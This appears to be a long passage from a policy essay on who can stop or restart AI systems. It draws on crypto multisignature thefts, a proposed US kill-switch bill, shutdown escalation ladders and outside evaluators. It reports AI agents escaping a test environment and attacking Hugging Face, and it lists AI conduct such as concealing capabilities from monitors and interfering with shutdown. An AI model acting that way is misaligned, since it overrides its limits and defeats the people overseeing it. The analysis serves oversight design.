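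Governments decide most of what outsiders learn about nuclear weapons, so the public record probably leaves out some failures. The Nautilus Institute obtained the instruction on measuring crews through a freedom of information request, and the 1950 agreement was secret when LeMay made it. PTI, in contrast, broadcasts its key ceremonies and announced the postponement of one within a day of finding the jammed safe.

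The votes in these fields also concern fairly simple questions. A reactor channel compares a reading with a limit, a launch crew checks that an order is genuine, and a crypto officer watches staff follow a published script. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had the harder task of judging what the agents' behaviour meant. We can infer little from long experience with reactors and key ceremonies about whether a vote among several such staff would have stopped the test.

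## Operating records from blockchains

Determined attackers constantly target cryptocurrency systems but have rarely targeted reactor instruments or key ceremonies. Many cryptocurrency systems protect money with *k*-of-*n* control, and some of the thieves work for the North Korean government. The stolen money usually moves across a public ledger, so anyone can add up the loss.

A *blockchain* is a ledger of this kind. Many computers keep copies of it, and participants called *validators* check new transactions and agree on which to add. The ledger grows only while enough validators keep approving additions, so it works under a kind of renewal rule. A *multisignature wallet* is an account on the ledger that pays out only after a set number of its key holders have signed, such as three out of five.

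### Nine keys at Ronin

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. Ronin's *bridge* held money that users had moved from the larger Ethereum blockchain and paid it out when five of nine validators signed. On 23 March 2022, thieves with five validators' keys took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Molly White, who records the industry's failures on the website Web3 is Going Just Great, valued the loss at more than $625 million.

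Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The fifth key belonged to Axie DAO, a community organisation that supports the game. In November 2021, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf during a period of heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore get Axie DAO's signature too.

Counting owners instead of keys shows how much protection was missing. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each owner, independently of the others, and a different owner runs each of the five validators outside Sky Mavis.

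| Who controls the nine keys | Owners the attacker needs | Chance that the attacker gets five keys |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate owners | 5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Sky Mavis has four, five other owners have one each | 2 | 1 in 88 |
| The same, but Sky Mavis can also sign for Axie DAO | 1 | 1 in 20 |

In the last row, nine keys protected the money no better than one would have. A designer who listed fail-prone sets, the groups of holders that might fail together, would have put all five keys in one set only if they had remembered a permission that was supposed to have ended months earlier.

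Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. If Sky Mavis can no longer sign for Axie DAO, an attacker must now compromise Sky Mavis and four other owners. The chance of that is about one in 670,000 on the same assumptions. But if each validator is behind 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two are behind 7 percent of the time, and nobody can withdraw money until eight are up to date.

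Requiring eight of nine validators to approve is reasonable for payments, because a late withdrawal does little harm. The same rule might be reasonable for restarting an AI system, but it would be dangerous for stopping one, because any two validators could block the stop and Sky Mavis could do so alone.

The company blamed the theft on the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators helps only if they have new owners, because with 900 keys divided in the same proportions and a threshold of 500, the thieves would still have needed to compromise only Sky Mavis.

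Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, admits that Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis paused the bridge once it learned of the theft, but the money was already gone.

### Three signers and one screen

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, required three separate people, its chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives, to approve transfers from the wallet that held much of its ether. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but their signatures gave thieves control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same value.

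All three signers used wallet software from one supplier, Safe. The thieves had obtained a Safe developer's credentials and changed what the software displayed. Zhou wrote that every signer saw the correct address on the screen, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). Six days after the theft, Bybit (2025) announced that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to the exchange's own systems. Because the signers' errors were perfectly correlated, the three counted as one independent signer under Kohli's formula for AI judges.

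The signers could also have checked the transaction on the hardware device that stores the keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, who said that they approved it without verifying its full details there. A rule for restarting an AI system could require each holder to read the order on a device that doesn't use the shared software. But holders who have approved hundreds of routine orders may stop reading them.

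Bybit also had an AI system that inspected suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told the magazine that such systems look for unusual patterns, but a transaction that privileged users have been tricked into approving may look normal.

The chief financial officer phoned Zhou about half an hour after Zhou signed, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Bybit noticed its loss far sooner than Ronin did, but a single signed transaction had already handed over the wallet.

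### Thefts in 2026

Attackers have kept targeting the people and systems that approve transfers. According to The Defiant, a crypto news site, the security company Blockaid found that 74 percent of the money stolen in the first half of 2026 was taken through compromised keys, signing systems or privileged access. One victim, KelpDAO, lost $292 million in April because a single compromised verifier could approve a transfer.

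Drift, a trading platform, had a five-member Security Council with administrative powers. On 1 April an attacker took over those powers and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Over the previous week, the attacker had tricked council members into signing transactions that gave up control, then kept the signatures for later. Transactions on that blockchain normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signature valid indefinitely. According to Clapp's *DeFi's security crisis*, the council had also just switched to a rule that let two of its five members act with no waiting period.

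Four Pillars, a research firm, blamed the low threshold and the lack of other safeguards. A higher threshold would have forced the attacker to trick more people, though at Bybit the thieves tricked everyone they needed. A waiting period seems more useful, because it gives members who did not sign a chance to object. Similarly, approvals for an AI restart should expire quickly, and the restart should take effect only after a delay. A stop order should also expire, but it should take effect immediately.

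In the largest theft so far, which involved no quorum of people, thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, mostly in about 20 minutes. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, reports that nobody stole Binance's keys and that the company's own systems signed the thieves' transactions. Exchanges keep some money in wallets that pay customers without a person approving each payment. Anyone who controlled the system that requests signatures could therefore move that money without stealing the keys.

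Other companies then limited the loss by freezing roughly half of the stolen assets, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). These companies issue *stablecoins*, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and can freeze tokens they have issued. Donnelly puts the frozen amount at $2.84 billion and says the thieves held another $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. This is the best recent evidence for giving someone central power to stop things. Issuers also use this power for other purposes, as Tether did in January 2026 when it froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

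### Twenty-six validators in different time zones

On 6 October 2022, a thief exploited a flaw in a bridge on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain Binance helped create, and obtained two million new coins worth nearly $570 million. The network's developers contacted its 26 active validators one by one, and the validators stopped the whole network. BNB Chain (2022) acknowledged the next day that time zones had slowed this down. BNB Chain's *A Decentralized Response* (2022) reports that stopping the network took around five hours. The thief got away with about $100 million, so the halt and the freezes that partners made on other blockchains saved roughly four-fifths of the money.

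Critics asked how decentralised a network could be if it could stop on request. Fortune (2022) reported that Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, had written that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the network. BNB Chain replied that Binance was only a sponsor and that nobody could control the validators' decisions. It also cited the five hours as evidence that the network was not under central control.

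The five hours of phone calls and messages suggest that Binance could not switch the network off itself. But if validators reliably do what one caller asks, they give little protection against a caller who is mistaken, corrupt or an impostor. Knowing how often they had refused a request would help more than knowing how many there were, but this was the network's first halt.

The caller may not have needed all 26 validators. BNB Chain says an attacker would have to compromise eight nodes to keep the blockchain from working properly. If honest validators can stop the blockchain in the same way, eight who respond quickly are enough.

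Validators also stopped an entire network in September 2026. An attacker had spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June, and won a vote that gave control of applications holding $9.5 million. This attacker could buy the votes directly, without the conditional bribes that Dal Bó's attacker needs to buy a committee so cheaply. Validators paused the related Cosmos Hub network for about 24 hours, which delayed all its other users too, and the attacker got away with $1.8 million, as White recounted in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

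### Freezing two accounts on Sui

The Sui blockchain allowed a narrower stop. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reports that Cetus detected the attack at 10:40 UTC, closed its main pool of money 17 minutes later and suspended all affected contracts by 11:20.

Much of the stolen money was still on Sui. Chainflow, a company that runs a validator, explained that each validator has a list of addresses whose transactions it will ignore, and can decide for itself which addresses to add. Validators added the thief's two addresses and froze $162 million, or 73 percent of the loss, while everyone else could still use the network. According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, the validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation and did not hold a vote.

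The objection was similar to the one against BNB Chain. Cointelegraph's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* quotes a user who argued that if only 114 validators could freeze wallets when they wanted, Sui was "anything but decentralized". A narrow freeze does less damage than a full halt, but it is easier to use against one unpopular customer because other customers keep their service and have no reason to complain.

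Returning the money took more agreement than freezing it, an arrangement also recommended in quorum theory. The validators had to change the software so that it could move money out of the thief's accounts without the thief's signature. The Sui Foundation organised a vote and left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral. Voting began on 27 May and could have lasted a week, but it ended after two days with 90.9 percent of the stake in favour.

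The money then went to a wallet that needed four of six keys to release it. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec held two keys each, so any two of the three organisations could move the money together, but none could do so alone.

### How long different groups take

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. Someone could in principle have used an emergency power in 601 of them. Elem and Talmon found 130 uses of such powers, verified the details of 52, and compared the results by who made the decision.

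| Who decided | Cases | Median time to contain the incident | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A general vote or similar process | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Success here seems to mean roughly the share of money saved or recovered, since Sui counts as 73 percent. The last row does not show that voting is the best way to stop a theft, because its five cases mostly concern recovery, as Elem and Talmon warn. On Sui, for example, validators had frozen the money before anyone voted. Nine cases are too few to establish that councils do better than key holders. The difference in speed is more believable because it has an obvious cause.

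Even the fastest group would often respond too late. Binance lost most of the money in 20 minutes, so a response after half an hour would not have helped. Only an automatic pause can defend against a theft that fast, provided the attacker does not also control the pause.

The paper gives a formula for choosing between groups:

Expected cost = cost of concentrated power + Σ (probability of incident) × (time to contain × damage per unit of time + disruption from the stop)

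Suppose a platform has a 2 percent chance each year of a theft that would drain $100 million an hour. If a council takes 75 minutes to act and the key holders take 30, using the council adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.75 hours × $100 million per hour, or $1.5 million a year. The council is the better choice if users' distrust of a small group of key holders would cost the platform more than that. Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can measure this distrust with much confidence.

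The formula also counts the disruption from a stop only once, however long the stop lasts. This may be a fair simplification for a short trading pause, but in a hospital that relies on an AI model, the disruption grows the longer the model stays off.

Narrow stops, which affected particular accounts or features, worked about as well as broad ones, which affected a whole application or network. Their average success was 43.5 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for broad stops. But a narrow stop can leave an attacker with another way to move funds. In November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief still got away with 78.5 percent of the money by authorising transfers through a different address.

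The same month, thieves exploited a flaw in the Balancer trading platform. Its designers had given each pool of money a pause switch that stopped working after a fixed period, to reassure users that the power to interfere would not last forever. The team paused the newer pools and contained the loss, but it could no longer pause pools whose period had run out, and the theft succeeded there. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend that a pause power expire only once the software has passed specific security tests. They also want emergency councils to need regular reauthorisation, since governments have often renewed "temporary" emergency powers for decades.

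Some platforms let one holder act quickly and give a group broader power. On Liqwid, a lending platform, the core team can halt part of the system with one signature within 5 to 15 minutes, and a separate group can pause it with four signatures.

### What a ledger makes easier

These cases show how quorums fail but not how often. A signer's refusal to approve a fraudulent transfer is rarely reported, and the 52 interventions are those with the best records. Much of the detail also comes from companies explaining their own losses. Ronin had a reason to blame the number of validators, and BNB Chain to call its validators independent.

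A large theft is also easier to recognise than most AI incidents. Once Cetus had reported the missing money, Sui's validators had little reason to doubt that a theft had occurred.

Blockchains differ from AI systems most in having one official record. If most validators refuse a thief's transaction, the thief cannot spend the stolen money on that network, and a private copy of the ledger is worthless. But a copy of an AI model works just as well on a computer whose owner ignores the stop order. Such a copy is more like the $100 million that left BNB Smart Chain for other networks, because the 26 validators who stopped their own network had no power over that money.

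## Who may order an AI system stopped under current and proposed rules

The validators who halted BNB Smart Chain ran the machines themselves, so they needed no legal authority to do it. AI companies can likewise shut down their own models, but it is much less clear who may order them to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) concludes that Congress has given nobody that power, and that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but let no official halt a system. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

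In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models using export controls, which are normally used to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The president had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, but according to Perez it did not say who could halt a model and gave no legal basis for the export-control directive. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it.

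The government can also get a company to comply without an order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, because officials asked it to. The request was backed only by voluntary agreements, so OpenAI presumably had nothing to challenge in court.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

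The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular accounts, cut off users and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system or moving its work to an earlier version, and the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

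Before ordering a stop, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their consent. The company must then carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, notify users, and confirm that it has complied. The table shows the process from beginning to end.

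| Step | Who acts | Single point of failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident within 15 days | The company | Yes, for missed stops, unless the Secretary hears of the incident another way |
| Consult | The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | No, because the order does not need their consent |
| Determine that there was an incident and order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Yes, for missed and wrongful stops |
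| Carry out the order | The company | Yes, for missed stops |
| Verify compliance | The Secretary's department | Only if the company has falsely confirmed the stop |
| Reconsider the order within five days of a petition | The same Secretary | Yes, for prolonging a wrongful stop until a court acts |
| Review the order | A federal appeals court in Washington | Yes, for a wrongful stop that the Secretary will not reverse |

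Suppose the company fails to report 10 percent of incidents, the Secretary fails to order 10 percent of necessary stops, and the company fails to carry out 10 percent of orders. If these failures are independent, 27 percent of emergencies would not lead to a stop (1 − 0.9³), the same share as under a rule requiring agreement from three holders who each fail 10 percent of the time. But this process lacks that rule's protection against wrongful stops, because the Secretary alone can order one and the company has strong reasons to obey.

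The company can still stop its system without an order, so the chain matters only when the company has chosen not to. Such a company may also be slow to report and obey, so the three failures are likely to occur together. The government's power would probably help most with a company that reports honestly and follows orders but does not want to stop while its competitors continue.

If OpenAI's alarm of 27 June 2026 had started the fifteen-day reporting period, the company could have met the deadline by reporting on 12 July. By then, its agents were already breaking into Hugging Face. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and investigate without a report, but would first need a reason for suspicion.

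A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum fine exceeds the daily AI revenue of any company that earns less than $7.3 billion a year from AI. A company that earns more might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to shut down. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would take more time.

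### Appeals and restarts

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. Under the bill, no answer within five days counts as a refusal, so the official whose judgement the company disputes can reject the petition without responding.

The company can also petition the appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, but federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it. The court is the only party in the chain that can overrule the Secretary, and only to end a stop. If the Secretary has grown too close to a developer and refuses to order a necessary stop, the bill gives nobody a way to appeal. It also gives customers, such as hospitals, no right to appeal when they lose a model they rely on.

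The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart. Unless a court intervenes, the Secretary alone decides when the system may run again. This reverses the quorum theory principle that a restart should require wider agreement than a stop. A corrupt Secretary could keep a safe system off or let a dangerous one back on. Having orders lapse after a week unless a judge renewed them would limit the Secretary's power to keep a safe system off, but it would need an exception for systems that remained dangerous.

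### Incidents the bill may not cover

The bill's covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others, which have no minimum level of harm, are interfering with a lawful shutdown, concealing a capability or action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the system's developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that altered a test to pass it might meet the last description. The Secretary must respond proportionately and decides what counts as proportionate.

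In other respects, the power is narrow. The incident must already have occurred, so the Secretary could not order a stop merely because a disaster seemed likely. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter, described the bill as letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", but that is roughly the standard the bill suggests for the companies' own graduated measures, not for the Secretary's emergency power.

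The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. This exclusion could cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. Yet according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind that break-in and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing".

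The Anthropic case is no easier to fit under the emergency power, because a way around Fable's safeguards creates a risk of misuse by humans, and the company said nobody had shown any harm. The power does not clearly cover either of the two cases its sponsors gave as reasons for it.

The bill does not require companies to submit AI systems for testing before deployment, although ControlAI, which supports it, wrote that it would in a 5 Calls campaign page, *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*.

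In early August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that continuing hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent. Congress had still passed no such law by early October, when Perez updated *The Law of Stop*.

### A Senate bill, Britain and the European Union

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would leave the company to decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy can still pursue the bill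 through the ordinary process.

Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The House bill's revenue and computing thresholds would exempt most makers of medical software, but a prescription tool that runs on a large company's model would still fail if that model were stopped.

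Kennedy's approach removes the risk that the government wrongly stops a system, but it does little about failures to stop a system that should be stopped. Companies can already switch off the models they run themselves, and the Senate bill would not force a reluctant company to do so. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use their own kill switches, and the bill would not change those incentives.

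Hale (2026) reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The report's title, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British order could not stop a model on American servers, but it could stop one running in a British data centre. Shutdowns ordered in other countries can also affect Britain, as happened to the hospitals that lost Fable in June.

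The European Commission has formal powers that US officials lack. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Such a restriction can cut off European customers, but it does not switch off servers running the model elsewhere. The Act also requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify who may use the button, when, or who is accountable if nobody does.

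In early December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the European law, like the House bill, does not clearly cover the stage of development at which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

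### Six ways to stop a system, and who controls them

A lawful order to stop an AI system still has to be carried out on the machines that run it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examines what US authorities could do about a dangerous system if the companies involved did not act voluntarily. It arranges the possible responses as a ladder that ends with cutting the electricity, the least precise and most costly option.

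| Step | Response | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer and the deployer, the firm that puts the model to use |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | The developer and the cloud provider |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator |
| 5 | Compel disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the operator of a shared data centre |
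| 6 | Disconnect from the electrical grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government |

Private companies control the first five steps. If a data-centre operator refuses to act or nobody can reach it, a court can order it to shut down, but this takes time. Disconnecting a site from the network requires many companies to cooperate, under legal powers that are untested or unsuited to the purpose.

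Cutting the power is not much easier. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Even if they could, on-site backup power could keep data centres running, as it did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The researchers conclude that the realistic route to a forced shutdown is through the courts, and that the grid is "at best a weak backstop". Officials also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

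The higher steps become necessary when a developer will not or cannot act, when it has lost control of its own tools, or when the people responsible can't agree in time that the danger is real. Colgan and colleagues warn that a single cause might produce all of these problems. The study covers only authority within the United States, and only systems that run on identifiable hardware and cannot quickly resume elsewhere.

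In its main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from a developer, adapts it and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system or the hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act would help little in this case. The developer earns enough for the bill to cover it but can't shut the system down. The firm could, but it probably earns less than $500 million from the system, so the Secretary couldn't order it to do anything unless the annual rules had already widened the definition. The data centre's owner only rents out space and also seems to fall outside the bill.

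Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. To address part of this problem, Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it, combined with emergency authority to give orders to infrastructure companies.

Perez's data suggest that legal authority matters more for some harms than for others. Two language models from different laboratories classified about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Of the 1,213 that Perez kept, about 80 percent involved no stop. When a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and the technical ability to stop for physical harms and AI agents. The bill's requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down would therefore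 do more about agents, the systems the sponsors worry about most, than a new power for the Secretary would. These figures are rough, because language models tend to make the same mistakes and because incidents stopped early are less likely to be recorded.

### Should the government have a switch?

The campaign group ControlAI wants shutdown switches at several levels. Companies would have their own, and a government could halt several companies at once. A world leader with evidence that systems of a certain size were catastrophically dangerous could alert other leaders, who would shut down comparable systems in their own countries. ControlAI compares this to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour.

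It also proposes a drill in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not take part. Learning whether the switches work is worth losing ten minutes of service a year. The drill would also show which hospitals and utilities have no substitute for the model they use, ideally with enough warning to keep anyone from being hurt. But a planned drill tests only the equipment and its operators, not whether a government would decide correctly on incomplete evidence.

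Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Both Kennedy's bill and Lieu's would require that ability, but the poll doesn't settle whether a company or a cabinet secretary should use it.

Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill names a decision-maker but leaves that person to choose between suspending one account and shutting down a whole system, guided only by a proportionality requirement.

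The main fear about a government switch is political abuse. A president who wanted to punish an AI company could press the Secretary to find that one of its models had concealed a capability. The company would have to obey while it appealed, and it could lose customers to competitors even if it won. A president could also protect a favoured company by preventing an order, which would be harder to notice. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order but not after a decision not to issue one. It also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence in either case.

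Requiring the consent of the two officials whom the Secretary now only consults would create a three-out-of-three rule. This would help against a Secretary who was bribed or mistaken, but it would do little against a president, who appoints all three and can dismiss any of them. Because all three could fail together, quorum theory would treat them as one fail-prone set. Requiring the consent of a judge or the head of an independent body would protect better against a president. Either requirement would cause delay, which would do the most harm in the emergencies that justify giving the power to an official at all.

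Some opponents think a mandatory switch is itself dangerous, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its title. The serious version of this worry is that if power grids and hospitals come to depend on a few models, an intruder who can imitate an official order could shut them all down together. This is a stronger argument for authenticating orders and keeping substitutes ready than for giving up the ability to stop models, since companies need that ability to deal with faults and criminals, and an intruder who took over a company could misuse it whether or not a law required it.

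Letting anyone order a shutdown would avoid relying on a minister who might abuse the power or a company that might put its own interests first, but people might leave it to others to act. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside him. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. One case is weak evidence, and research that Perez cites found that bystanders intervene in nine out of ten public conflicts. Still, the accident looks like free-riding, and an AI emergency would usually be harder to recognise.

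### A board that could not make its decision stick

Company boards already have the authority to stop a product. OpenAI's board was unusually independent of investors because it belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had made the decision, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

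The 2023 dispute at OpenAI was not about shutting down an AI system. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that later reviewed the events found that the board's decision resulted from a breakdown of trust with Altman, not from concern about product safety. The dispute still shows that a formal majority may not be enough to carry out a decision. The directors had the votes, but the staff could leave en masse and Microsoft could hire them. A board that ordered a profitable model withdrawn might meet the same resistance from employees whose shares would lose value. Its position would probably be stronger if it could point to a specific danger, which the directors in 2023 did not do in public.

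### Evaluators who can look but cannot stop

Outside evaluators can give a board or a government information that does not come from management. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's first account described a single system that had strayed from its task. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated independently. According to Perez, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. Their findings and OpenAI's technical report replaced the earlier account, but neither appeared until 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in.

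Evaluators with permanent access might learn of a problem sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding them in AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

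OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can restrict or close the bank, but neither company announced any power for its evaluators to pause or stop a system. Evaluators who find something alarming can tell the company and, subject to the limits on publication, the public. This may be enough if managers are honest but poorly informed, as OpenAI's seem to have been in early July, but not if they understand the danger and want to continue. A report published after a requested delay may also come too late to matter.

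OpenAI's evaluators are somewhat less likely to soften their criticism to keep their access because they come from four organisations, and the company would find it harder to silence all of them. But METR works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about two of the leading developers at once.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much from the people who work inside the company. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

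The three researchers dispute this account, the Associated Press reported, and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how the researchers communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

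Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outsiders see its systems needs rules about confidential information, and an employee with good intentions can break them. The public evidence does not show which rules the researchers broke or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach on another subject the same way.

The effect on oversight depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. An employee who thinks a careless message to an evaluator could end a career will send fewer messages, including some the evaluator should have received. OpenAI could reduce this risk by specifying in advance what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside its management decide disputes about it. The agreement it announced with METR about five weeks after the dismissals gives METR its own formal channel, but METR and OpenAI have to agree on what METR may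 examine there.

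## Proposals to put AI chips under the joint control of several parties

Almost every power described so far depends on a company to carry out orders. Some researchers instead want AI chips to enforce decisions, by following only rules or running only on licences that several parties have signed. The parties could be rival states such as the United States and China. The idea grew out of 2024 proposals to govern AI through the computing power it needs.

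### Splitting a key

In a digital signature scheme, whoever holds the secret *private key* can sign a message, and anyone with the matching *public key* can check the signature. A *threshold signature* scheme splits the private key into *n* shares, so that any *k* holders can sign together but fewer cannot.

One way to split a secret uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis. Three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. To require three holders, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes do the same with very large whole numbers.

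In a threshold signature scheme, each holder computes a partial signature from their own share of the key, without ever reassembling the key. Anyone can combine *k* of these partial signatures into one complete signature, which a chip checks against a single public key. In the multisignature wallets that thieves emptied, by contrast, each holder has a complete key and the ledger counts the signatures. Many threshold schemes also hide which holders took part, which may make votes harder to buy but prevents anyone from finding out afterwards who approved a bad rule.

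### A second processor beside the chip

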